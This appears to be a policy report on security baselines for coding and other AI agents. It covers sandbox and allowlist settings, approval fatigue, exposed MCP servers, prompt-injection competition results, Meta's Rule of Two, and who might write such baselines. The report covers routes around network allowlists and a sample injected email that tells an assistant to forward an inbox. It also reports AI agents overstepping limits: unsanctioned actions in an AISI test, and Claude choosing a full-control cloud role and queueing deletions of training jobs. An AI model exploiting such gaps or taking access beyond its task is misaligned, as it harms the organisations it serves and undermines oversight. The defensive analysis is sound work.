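| | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot cloud agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off (21 Oct 2026) | On; commands can write only in the workspace and temporary folders (31 Aug 2026) | Runs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service (25 Aug 2026) | Off (2026) |
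| Network | No allowlist for commands while the sandbox is off (21 Oct 2026) | Off for commands (31 Aug 2026) | Firewall on, with GitHub's recommended allowlist (25 Aug 2026) | No sandbox limit on outgoing traffic (2026); accepts connections only from its own machine (25 Nov 2026) |
| Approval | A second model reviews actions in interactive sessions (24 Nov 2026) | The user approves actions that go beyond the sandbox (31 Aug 2026) | GitHub adds a warning about blocked requests to the proposed code change (25 Aug 2026) | None for commands on the host (2026) |
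| What an administrator can lock | Sandbox and hosts (21 Oct 2026); permission modes (24 Nov 2026) | Sandbox modes, approval policies, hosts and MCP servers (6 June 2026) | Firewall, recommended list and repositories' own additions (25 Aug 2026) | The owner controls the configuration; an audit command reports departures from the defaults (25 Nov 2026) |

These four products rely on different things for security, whereas the Windows 2000 guides nearly matched before they merged. Codex relies mainly on a sandbox, Claude Code on a reviewing model, and GitHub on a remote machine with a firewall. OpenClaw assumes that one trusted person, its owner, controls the machine, so the project calls running commands without approval "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". Separate benchmarks for each product could accommodate these designs, but the people writing them would first have to agree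 on what every agent must be prevented from doing.

OpenClaw's *Security* comes closest to the benchmark format. It offers hardened configurations to copy and an audit command that can fix some problems automatically. Each finding has a fixed identifier, such as `gateway.bind_no_auth`, so two auditors could compare results. However, the vendor alone decides what counts as a finding.

A locked setting may also fail to apply without anyone noticing. Codex can download a company's policy when a user signs in, but if the download fails and it has no valid saved copy, it continues without that policy. If a company delivers one policy from Anthropic's servers and another in a file on each machine, Claude Code by default applies only the first, apart from a few keys, and gives no warning. GitHub added organisation-wide firewall controls in April 2026, but by default each repository still chose its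 own settings, according to *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026). An auditor therefore has to check the configuration in force on the machine, as with the SSH server whose real setting was in a separate file.

### A complete entry

The network allowlist is one of the most concrete controls from NIST, NSA and CISA, and Claude Code has settings for it. An entry for it in the CIS format might look like this.

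| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Title | Restrict the agent's network access to an allowlist |
| Applies to | Claude Code 2.1.285 or later on macOS, Linux and WSL2 |
| Description | A proxy outside the sandbox lets commands connect only to listed hosts |
| Rationale | Whether an attacker steers the agent or it misbehaves unprompted, its commands cannot connect directly to unknown hosts |
| Impact | Commands that need an unlisted host fail; some tools fail even with listed hosts |
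| Default value | Sandbox off, list of allowed hosts empty |
| Mapping | PR.IR-01 in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework |

At Level 1, developers can add hosts in their own settings. At Level 2, only an administrator can.

| Setting | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `sandbox.enabled` | `true` | `true` |
| `sandbox.failIfUnavailable` | `true` | `true` |
| `sandbox.allowUnsandboxedCommands` | `false` | `false` |
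| `sandbox.network.strictAllowlist` | `true` | `true` |
| `sandbox.network.allowManagedDomainsOnly` | Not set | `true` |
| `sandbox.excludedCommands` | Documented exceptions | None |
| `WebFetch` and `WebSearch` tools | Normal permission rules | Denied |
| `HTTPS_PROXY` | Optional | The company's monitored gateway |

One entry needs so many settings because each closes a way around the list of allowed hosts. Without `allowUnsandboxedCommands` set to `false`, the model can retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. Without `strictAllowlist`, Claude Code may prompt a person or a reviewing model to approve an unlisted host, and in `bypassPermissions` mode it connects without approval. The built-in web tools don't go through the sandbox, so Level 2 denies them separately.

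**Audit.** An auditor or scanner would take these steps:

1. Run `/status` in Claude Code and confirm that the line `Setting sources` includes `Enterprise managed settings`.
2. Compare the managed settings with the table. Then open the developer's own file, `~/.claude/settings.json`, and look for `excludedCommands` entries and proxy ports, either of which can send traffic around the list.
3. Ask Claude to run `curl` against a listed host. The connection should succeed.
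4. Ask Claude to run `curl https://example.com`, with that host off the list. The proxy should refuse with a 403 error.
5. For Level 2, find the successful request in the gateway's log, and confirm that Claude can't open `example.com` with its web tool.

Step 3 guards against a false pass, since a laptop with no internet connection would also fail to reach `example.com`. The error code in step 4 guards against another false pass, in which the permission mode blocks the command before it runs and the network is never tested.

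**Remediation.** On Linux, the administrator saves a file like this one as `/etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json`. The file sets Level 2 for a project that uses one package registry and one internal code server.

```json
{
  "permissions": { "deny": ["WebFetch", "WebSearch"] },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false,
    "network": {
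      "strictAllowlist": true,
      "allowManagedDomainsOnly": true,
      "allowedDomains": ["registry.npmjs.org:443", "git.example.com:443"]
    }
  },
  "env": { "HTTPS_PROXY": "http://gateway.example.com:8080" }
}
```

The entries include port numbers because an entry without one allows every port on the host. When Claude Code passes traffic to a company gateway, it no longer checks whether a permitted hostname resolves to a local address, so the gateway has to block those connections.

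Many database drivers and plain SSH ignore the proxy, so they can't connect from inside the sandbox even to a permitted host. A developer who needs them will want an entry in `excludedCommands`, and an excluded command can reach any host. Administrators can't stop developers from changing that setting in their own files, so the audit includes it.

An agent can still send data out through a host on the allowlist. Anyone can open an account on a public code site, so an agent allowed to contact the site might be able to post a company's files there. Anthropic warns that the proxy can read only the host name a program requests, and that a program may be able to use a permitted name to reach a different host. OpenAI's experience suggests that an allowlist is workable for software development. OpenAI says its own staff use Codex with a managed list and need approval for unfamiliar hosts. That is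 slightly looser than Level 1 here, and a small firm may find even that list tedious to maintain.

### One list for each job

The entry above suits a coding agent, but it would do much less for an assistant that handles email or an agent that answers a company's customers.

| | Coding agent | Email assistant | Customer service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text from strangers | Packages, web pages, bug reports | Most incoming mail | Every conversation |
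| Files and commands | Project folder, sandboxed commands | Attachments, no commands | Neither |
| Network | Package registries and code host | Mail service | The company's own systems |
| Action that needs approval | Publishing code | Writing to a new recipient | A refund above a set limit |
| Who approves | The programmer | The mailbox's owner | A member of staff |
| Memory | Separate for each project | Separate for each mailbox | Separate for each customer |

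An email assistant has to contact the mail service, which will deliver a message to anyone. A network allowlist with that single host would pass the audit even if the agent forwarded the owner's contracts to a stranger. It is more useful to restrict the email tool so that the agent can draft messages freely but needs approval to send one to an address the owner has never written to. That blocks some legitimate work, such as replying to a new client overnight.

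A customer service agent talks to outsiders, so asking the customer to approve a refund would not be a safeguard. The agent needs access only to the records of the customer it is talking to, and the company's database has to enforce that limit for each conversation. Messaging also needs limits, because by default an OpenClaw agent with the messaging tool can send messages across conversations and between chat services. That is useful for a personal assistant, but it would let a support agent pass one customer's details to another.

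Profiles could handle these differences. CIS already divides many benchmarks by strictness, and an agent baseline could also have separate profiles for each job, with a Level 1 and a Level 2 for each. Codex's named profiles would suit this. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes these profiles, still in beta, which combine rules for files and network hosts. A company can base its own profile on a built-in one and keep its protections unless the company overrides them. Once an administrator lists the permitted profiles, Codex blocks all others, including any that OpenAI adds later.

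An agent baseline would need more than levels of strictness. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers three network policies, Restricted, Balanced and Open, with NemoClaw, its software for running OpenClaw more safely. Only Open includes Outlook, and it also allows Slack, Discord and Jira. Someone choosing from these three for an Outlook email assistant would have to allow several channels the assistant doesn't need.

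Many people will want one agent to do several jobs, but combining two profiles is risky. If a coding agent also reads the programmer's mail, any stranger who sends a message could try to influence a program that can run commands. Two agents with separate credentials would be safer. A scanner could enforce this separation by failing any agent whose approved tools come from more than one profile, although some users would resent having to copy a bug report from one agent to the other.

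## Where restrictions on agents stop working

People who find a restriction tedious often look for a way around it, and many agents provide one. An agent with all its restrictions in place can still do harm, because an attacker may misuse its access or it may have more access than its task needs. The vendor may also replace the model while the settings stay the same.

### Approving without reading

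A developer who works with a coding agent may have to answer dozens or even hundreds of permission prompts a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic reports that users reject only 3 percent of permission prompts but 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. The comparison is rough, since most prompts concern safe, routine commands and users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach. Still, it suggests that people look more closely when they have a real decision to make.

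Many users get rid of approval prompts altogether. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. The rule covered every shell command for 5 percent of users and any program in a language such as Python for another 43 percent, which gives the agent nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started in `bypassPermissions` mode. The Decoder reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience.

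A developer's personal rules could mislead an auditor. In Manual mode, a developer with a rule that allows Python won't be asked to approve any Python program. In `auto` mode, Claude Code ignores such broad rules so that the reviewing model can check the command. Manual mode may therefore be looser than `auto` even though it looks stricter, so a baseline has to check the rules as well as the mode.

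Suppose an agent makes 50 risky requests over several weeks, scattered among hundreds of harmless ones, and the person in charge reads one prompt in ten. Even if that person recognises every risky request they read, they will on average catch only five:

50 × 0.1 = 5

The other 45 go ahead. One in ten may sound like a caricature of carelessness, but Anthropic measured something close to it. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the reviewing model in `auto` mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. People who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time, but after 50 or more prompts the figure was about 5 percent. Applied to the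 50 requests, those rates would give roughly these results:

| Reviewer | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| A person who reads one prompt in ten | 5 | 45 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 7 | 43 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 |
| The reviewing model in `auto` mode | 44 or 45 | 5 or 6 |

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic was also arguing for its new default. It found a difference in real use as well. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of `auto` sessions. But users choose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may choose differently.

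In the study, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the model let through, which is little evidence that two reviewers do better than one. A baseline that adds a person's approval to the model's review will therefore gain little if the person also has to answer all the routine prompts.

The best reply is to block more requests automatically so that people have fewer to review. Suppose a person who is prompted about 50 risky requests catches five. If a sandbox blocks 40 of them and the person, who now sees few prompts, reads half of the remaining ten, they still catch only five. But five get through instead of 45, and nearly all of that improvement comes from the sandbox.

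Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. Gusto, a payroll software company, told Anthropic that permission fatigue had been pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely. A sandbox that blocks too much ordinary work would push them to bypass it too, unless an administrator can lock it.

### Agents and servers left open

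People who run an agent for themselves have no administrator to lock its settings. By default, OpenClaw accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and the project recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. But *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 21,639 OpenClaw control pages reachable from the internet on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required a secret token before a visitor could do anything.

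Other counts vary widely. *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that SecurityScorecard, a security company, found 40,214 exposed instances. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) puts the company's count at more than 135,000. These totals count agents that strangers can reach but not necessarily control, so they don't measure successful attacks. Even by the lowest count, a safe default did not keep thousands of agents off the public internet. In October, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) also reported that Censys had found 63 percent more exposed AI infrastructure than nine months before.

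MCP servers have a similar problem. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable services on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 eight days later. Some of the increase must reflect better coverage, because Censys had only just started looking. About 90 advertised a tool with a name like `run_command`. Censys did not try the tools, and some of the servers may have been tests or traps for attackers.

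Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, confirmed 7,973 live servers and found that 41 percent offered their tools without any login. That figure overstates the immediate danger, because most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But a single missing login can be serious. One server in the sample was a company's internal customer database, with more than 5,000 records that anybody could query.

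Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 servers in July and found that 91.8 percent lacked OAuth, the standard login method for MCP. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed key, as 29 percent of those in the study by Zhou and colleagues did, so the lack of OAuth does not mean that anyone can connect. Inspections are also hard to plan because servers disappear quickly. Of the servers Padilla had confirmed in one scan, 41.6 percent were gone three days later, so a company that lists its MCP servers once a quarter will miss many of them.

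The first version of MCP had no login method. A revision in March 2025 added one, but the protocol does not enforce it. Of the services that Censys found, 89 percent were using the March 2025 version, so updating the software evidently doesn't ensure that the login is turned on. New servers should refuse anonymous callers unless the owner decides otherwise, which is the default Amazon chose for its storage buckets. Some owners will still allow anonymous access for good reasons. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, from the cloud security company Wiz, notes that many servers allow it by design. But about 10 percent of the exposed servers in Wiz's data provided a way into a sensitive system, which few owners can have intended.

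### Harm through permitted actions

A login keeps strangers off the server, but it doesn't stop an authorised agent from reading text a stranger wrote. Instructions hidden in that text, known as prompt injection, can cause harm without making the agent do anything it is forbidden to do. For example, an email assistant that forwards contracts to a stranger uses only the mail service it is permitted to use.

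In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reported tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a framework from ETH Zurich in which a simulated agent encounters an attacker's instructions in data while working on an ordinary task. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI then developed new attacks against the same model with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and the strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time on tasks the team had set aside for testing.

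Both tests used the same model, so the rise from 11 to 81 percent shows how much a score can depend on whether anyone has designed attacks for that model. The model and the percentages are now long out of date, but testing only with old attacks can still understate how vulnerable an agent is.

Public competitions are one way to keep the attacks current. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a spring 2025 contest against 22 models and warns that a single successful attack can compromise an entire system. In a later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. For most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final answer to the user.

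The participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, or 3.2 percent of the total, and they succeeded against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

| Type of agent | Successful attempts |
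|---|---|
| Uses specialised tools, such as shopping or banking tools | 4.8% |
| Operates a screen, mouse and keyboard | 3.1% |
| Writes code | 2.5% |

Coding agents have the most detailed settings so far, but on this evidence they are not the easiest to hijack. The researchers suggest their coding scenarios may have resembled the models' safety training more closely than their other scenarios did.

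Models' general ability poorly predicted how well they resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that comparisons like this can help buyers understand the risks of the models they are considering.

The participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually lack these advantages, so the rates are not forecasts for a working office. Dziemian and colleagues treat them as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, and did not test attackers who could continue over several turns. Gray Swan, the company that hosted the contest, has repeated it with newer models, most recently in August 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI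 company Reflection, describes a three-week bug bounty against the harnesses that companies ship. That should be more useful to baseline writers, because their settings apply to the harness.

One 2026 evaluation did compare permission modes. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios ten times each in Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic published these success rates:

| Models | With a reviewing model | Without restrictions |
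|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |

The reviewer stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. But the Claude models did better without a reviewer than GPT-5.6 Sol did with one. A scanner that checked only the permission mode would have wrongly rated GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewer as the safer setup.

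The comparison has weaknesses. Trajectory Labs left out the protections in each vendor's own browser extension, and OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published. The attacks had also been optimised against an older Claude model, and nobody adapted them to the models under test, although doing so made a big difference in CAISI's work.

### Small rates and many attempts

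A success rate of 0.5 percent sounds low, but an attacker can send many emails. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.5 percent and 100 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 percent.

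| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes that the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next and that every attempt has the same chance of success. Neither assumption is quite true. When CAISI tried each of five attack tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. With *p* at 57 percent, the formula predicts almost 100 percent after 25 attempts.

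An average can hide large differences between tasks, which alone could explain the shortfall. If four of the five tasks each succeed 71 percent of the time and the fifth never does, the average for one attempt is 57 percent. After 25 attempts, the first four have almost certainly succeeded and the fifth still hasn't, so the average is about 80 percent. These rates are invented, but the example shows why repeating an attack that a model reliably resists may achieve nothing.

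The formula can also underestimate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures and change the next attempt. In the 13-model competition, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, even against the stronger models. The table is best read as a warning against treating a small success rate as zero. The same point affects how many trials an audit needs.

Defenders can reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets (*n*) as well as the chance that each attempt succeeds (*p*). A mail assistant that reads only messages from known contacts gives strangers no attempts, and one that stops after the first suspicious message gives them few. Neither measure depends on the model recognising every attack, but both make the assistant less useful to someone who expects mail from new customers.

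### The Rule of Two

Another approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what they can achieve. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties an agent may have:

- It processes text or data from untrustworthy sources.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" limits an agent to two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously and needs supervision by a person or some other reliable check. In Meta's example, an email assistant receives a message telling it to forward the contents of the inbox to an attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any of them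 prevents it.

| What the designer removes | How the assistant then works | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy text | Reads mail only from trusted senders | Help with mail from strangers |
| Private data | Runs in a test environment without the real inbox | Most of the assistant's purpose |
| Outside actions | Writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person checks the draft | Quick replies to new contacts |

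The rule is useful because nobody has to detect the malicious message. It also covers permissions that are dangerous only in combination, so a baseline could fail any unsupervised agent that has all three properties.

Many useful agents have all three properties. A coding agent with a strict network allowlist still installs packages that strangers wrote, reads private source code and contacts a package registry. The allowlist limits the agent's outside contact but doesn't eliminate it. Meta suggests that a coding agent with access to production systems could filter everything it reads by author, but few small companies could organise that.

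Meta also allows an agent to change its combination during a session. For example, it could research a question on the web, then permanently lose its outside connections before it opens internal records. An injected instruction from the web may still be in its memory, but the agent can no longer send the records out. The harness has to enforce the switch, because an agent under an attacker's influence can't be relied on to disconnect itself.

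A scanner could check the rule only partly. It can read which tools and credentials an agent has, but it can't easily tell whether a source is trustworthy. For example, a colleague's email may quote a stranger's. Meta proposes labeling each tool with which of the three properties it involves, which would help if developers labeled their tools honestly.

Meta's rule is weakest when an agent needs all three properties. Meta then usually expects a person to approve the agent's actions, but acknowledges that the person may approve them without checking. Approval fatigue makes this likely if every email or web request produces a prompt. The rule works best when designers use it to remove access and reserve supervision for a few actions. Meta also says the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

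### More access than the task needs

In July 2026, AISI found that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by a single model. It has found no resulting harm. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. It had accepted that risk for earlier models and did not revisit the decision in time. It now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

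Excess access can also matter in routine work. Kovacs (2026) reported that the research organisation Transluce found OpenAI agents probing websites for vulnerabilities during ordinary data collection. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude chose a cloud role with full control of the account. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of containers and queued deletions that would have ended AI training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.

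Anthropic's reviewing model blocked both commands, but the sessions presumably had credentials that would have let them succeed. With narrower credentials, the commands would have failed even if the reviewer had missed them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorised.

An agent may also have access to more than its own credentials allow. Wiz found MCP servers that log in to a database or another system with a stored credential and pass the results to whoever calls them. An agent with no database password can read the whole database through such a server. A baseline that limits only the agent's credentials would not prevent this, so Wiz recommends also restricting the server's credentials to the minimum.

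The usual approach is to give an agent no access at first and require a reason for each addition. But people often can't predict what a task will need, and developers who expect interruptions have an incentive to request everything at the start. Temporary access is a reasonable compromise. For example, an agent could get write access to one database through a credential that expires automatically after an hour.

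### After the model changes

A vendor's model update can change how an agent behaves even if the company using it keeps every setting the same. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against each competing model and some that had not taken part. The attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because the set contained only attacks that had already worked on some model.

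The newer model was probably more resistant, but the test favoured it because the set included attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none developed against Gemini 3 Pro. This matters because in CAISI's earlier test, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet also resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, until CAISI wrote new ones for it.

Changing how a model runs can have a smaller effect. Attacks succeeded 35 percent of the time against the ordinary version of Kimi K2 and 30 percent of the time against the version that reasons at length before it acts. A baseline that specified only "Kimi K2" would cover both versions.

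Vendors also update the models that review an agent's actions. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking `auto` mode, and Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer. Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. According to Anthropic, the new reviewer caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught. Overall, the share of attacks missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

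The update was a clear improvement, though a customer who relied on the reviewer to stop one of the 2 percent would have been worse off. The mode in the settings file was `auto` before and after the update, so an auditor who compared the two files would have found no difference.

One response is to pin the model version and test each new one before adopting it. A company that does this avoids surprises but may stay on the more vulnerable model, as anyone who delayed moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro might have. It seems better to allow updates quickly, require retesting within a few days, and keep the option to roll back.

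Limits enforced outside the model need less retesting when the model changes. If a proxy blocks a host, the host stays blocked whichever model makes the request. These limits still need some retesting, because a more capable model may find a gap in the sandbox that the old one missed. The company could then no longer rely much on its old test result, even though the sandbox would be no weaker.

### The same weakness everywhere

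If thousands of organisations use the same baseline settings, an attacker who finds a way past them at one can try it at all the others. The baseline would also be public, so the attacker could practise on a copy.

The competition results suggest that such attacks would often work against other models. The 44 attacks in the set that had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time against the other models. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. But attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. CAISI thinks the widely effective attacks may exploit weaknesses that models share in how they follow instructions. If so, a company that buys its agent and its reviewing model from different vendors will get less independence between the two than it hoped for.

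Censys found that 42.6 percent of exposed MCP services had exactly the same tools as at least one other service. A fault in a popular server is likely to recur wherever someone has installed a copy.

Agents already share weaknesses because most people keep the vendor's defaults. A baseline would replace one common configuration with a stricter one, and its publisher could send a correction to everyone who uses it. If each company came up with its own settings instead, many of the differences between them would be mistakes.

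The risk is smaller if organisations share the prohibitions and choose the permissions themselves. For example, a shared baseline could require every agent to use a network allowlist, while a hospital and a games studio list different hosts. An attacker who learned to send data out through the studio's code host would find that host blocked at the hospital. Combining protections that fail for different reasons also helps. Text that fools an agent may also fool the model reviewing the agent, but a network proxy doesn't interpret the text, so the attacker would have to find a separate fault in the proxy or a way out through a permitted host.

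## Who could write a credible agent baseline

Organisations that share a list of prohibitions have to trust whoever wrote it. Several public bodies and industry groups published advice on AI agents in 2025 and 2026, but none of those described here seems to have published exact settings for an agent product. Only the vendors have published such settings, each for its own products.

### Seven tests

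The older baselines suggest seven tests for anyone writing a new one. Participation should be open, because people outside the drafting group know which rules will break their software. The writers should also be independent of vendors. Independence is harder to define, but a more workable version is that no company decides alone what counts as secure for its own product. It can't mean excluding vendors altogether, because CIS now lets them draft benchmarks for their own products.

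A baseline's entries need exact values and automated checks, so that auditors reach the same result on every machine. They also need recorded reasons, so that people can tell when a rule is no longer needed. Numbered versions let a company and its auditor confirm that they are using the same edition. Revisions also have to keep up with the product, which was rarely urgent for Windows 2000 but is for Claude Code.

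Some of these tests conflict, because openness can slow a body down. A vendor's engineers can write exact values on the day they release a feature, but a community that invites objections needs weeks to hear them.

### The CIS guides

CIS began its work on agents with the security companies Astrix, which protects the accounts and keys that software uses, and Cequence, which protects the interfaces through which programs exchange data. CIS (2025) announced the partnership on 3 December 2025, and the partners published companion guides for language models, agents and MCP on 20 April 2026. In the post *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, Astrix executive Sander (2026) writes that each guide goes through the eighteen CIS Controls and explains how they apply to systems that don't always behave the same way.

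CIS's *Securing Agents and Autonomous Behavior* requires limits on each agent's privileges and strict tool allowlisting, which means a company must decide which tools an agent may call and block the rest. That is sound advice, but an administrator still has to work out which setting in Codex or Claude Code blocks the other tools. The guide also requires a person to approve high-impact actions. Auditors could disagree about whether merging code is high-impact, and a company could satisfy them with prompts that its staff approve without reading.

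CIS's MCP guide, *Securing the Integration Protocol*, comes closer to specifying settings. It mentions restricting bind addresses, the network addresses on which a server accepts connections, and denying new capabilities by default, so that a server can't add tools unnoticed after approval. A CIS Benchmark entry on bind addresses would also give the value for a particular server, `127.0.0.1`, which limits connections to the same machine, and a command for checking it.

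Sander describes one principle in the guides as a rule that a model's output is never an authorisation signal, so fixed rules outside the model have to decide whether an agent may touch a protected resource. Turning that principle into a setting would have large consequences. Claude Code's `auto` mode, for example, leaves many of those decisions to a second model. A strict auditor could fail every session in that mode, while a more lenient one might pass a session if the sandbox and the agent's credentials also set fixed limits. A framework can leave the interpretation to the reader, but a scanner has to be programmed with one.

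In July 2026 CIS added a workbook, which it describes as an interactive spreadsheet for tracking safeguards across language models, agents and MCP (CIS, 2026). A company can use the workbook to record that its agents have a tool allowlist, but it needs another program to check whether a developer's laptop actually has one.

Unlike a setting such as `PermitRootLogin no`, a safeguard without exact values leaves room for assessors to disagree about whether it has been met. Microsoft's *CIS Controls v8.1 Mapping for AI Agent Governance* compares the company's own agent toolkit with 42 CIS safeguards and rates 28 as fully addressed, ten as partly addressed and four as gaps. The first safeguard calls for a detailed inventory of an organisation's equipment. Microsoft counts it as fully addressed because the toolkit scans running processes, configuration files and code repositories for unregistered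 agents. Another assessor could reasonably object that a list of agents is not a list of equipment.

The guides therefore set goals, though a community could fairly easily turn a few items into settings. CIS presents the guides as an extension of its Controls, so the focus on goals is deliberate.

### Authors with something to sell

CIS (2026) describes the guides as the joint work of experts from all three organisations. Sander names Astrix as the principal author of the language model and agent guides and a contributor to the MCP guide, and adds that people from other industries also contributed.

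Both companies sell products for the problems the guides describe. In *CIS MCP Security Guide* (Dasher, 2026), Cequence's vice president of marketing writes that the MCP guide "defines what enterprises should do" and that the company's AI Gateway "operationalizes it". The post then matches the guide's concerns to the gateway's features one by one.

This doesn't make the advice bad. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend least privilege and tight control of credentials, and they don't sell gateways. Neither Astrix nor Cequence makes the leading agents, so they have little reason to be lenient with Anthropic or OpenAI. They are tempted instead to ask for more than a customer needs, particularly where their own products supply it. Specifying exact settings would limit that. A salesperson can argue that only a gateway satisfies a rule requiring auditable tool calls, but if the rule names the setting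 that turns on Codex's own log, the customer can see that the agent already has what the rule requires. CIS could also insist that every rule can be met without buying anything from the rule's authors.

In September 2026, CIS announced a pilot with OpenAI, whose Codex agent it might one day have to judge. State and local governments in the pilot use OpenAI's technology to find vulnerabilities, confirm them and decide which to fix first, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026). The pilot doesn't involve writing baselines. But CISA ended a cooperative agreement with CIS in 2025, and losing that federal support may make it harder for CIS to publish a rule that is awkward for a partner. Keeping the pilot's staff off any future Codex benchmark would be a simple precaution.

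### AI settings in existing baselines

The CIS Benchmarks would be the natural place for exact settings. In June 2026 the Center for Internet Security listed 21 new or updated benchmarks, covering databases, Linux, Kubernetes and much else, but none for an agent product. In July it listed eight updates and no new benchmarks, and again none covered an agent product.

The Microsoft 365 benchmark has started to cover AI, but only in a limited way. One new entry in version 7.0.0 requires at least one data-loss policy for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, so that it doesn't reveal personal or financial information to people who couldn't otherwise see it. None of the other new entries that Barrett (2026) describes in *What's New* restricts what an agent may do. Such a restriction could have been checked in the registry that Microsoft's admin centre already included by the start of May, which shows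 whether each agent is available or blocked and who can use it (Virtualization Review, *License to Thrill... Meet Agent 365*, 2026).

Baselines for Windows 11 do contain an exact rule on an AI product, Windows Copilot, which must be turned off. The CIS entry, in Tenable's *19.7.40.1 (L1) Ensure 'Turn off Windows Copilot' is set to 'Enabled'*, sets that policy to `Enabled`, and the Defense Department's *Copilot in Windows must be disabled for Windows 11* requires the same value. CIS's stated concern is that users will type sensitive information into the assistant and be unable to get it back, while the Defense Department's is about features that send system information to the vendor or download updates nobody controls.

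A ban is easy to agree on and easy to check, and two bodies can support it for different reasons. It doesn't help a company that wants to use the product. Most of the work in writing an agent baseline is choosing settings for an agent that is switched on, and neither entry is a precedent for that.

### NIST and CISA

CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the hijacking tests, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. This work could supply much of what a baseline needs, such as a common way to verify an agent's identity, but the initiative does not set configuration values for products.

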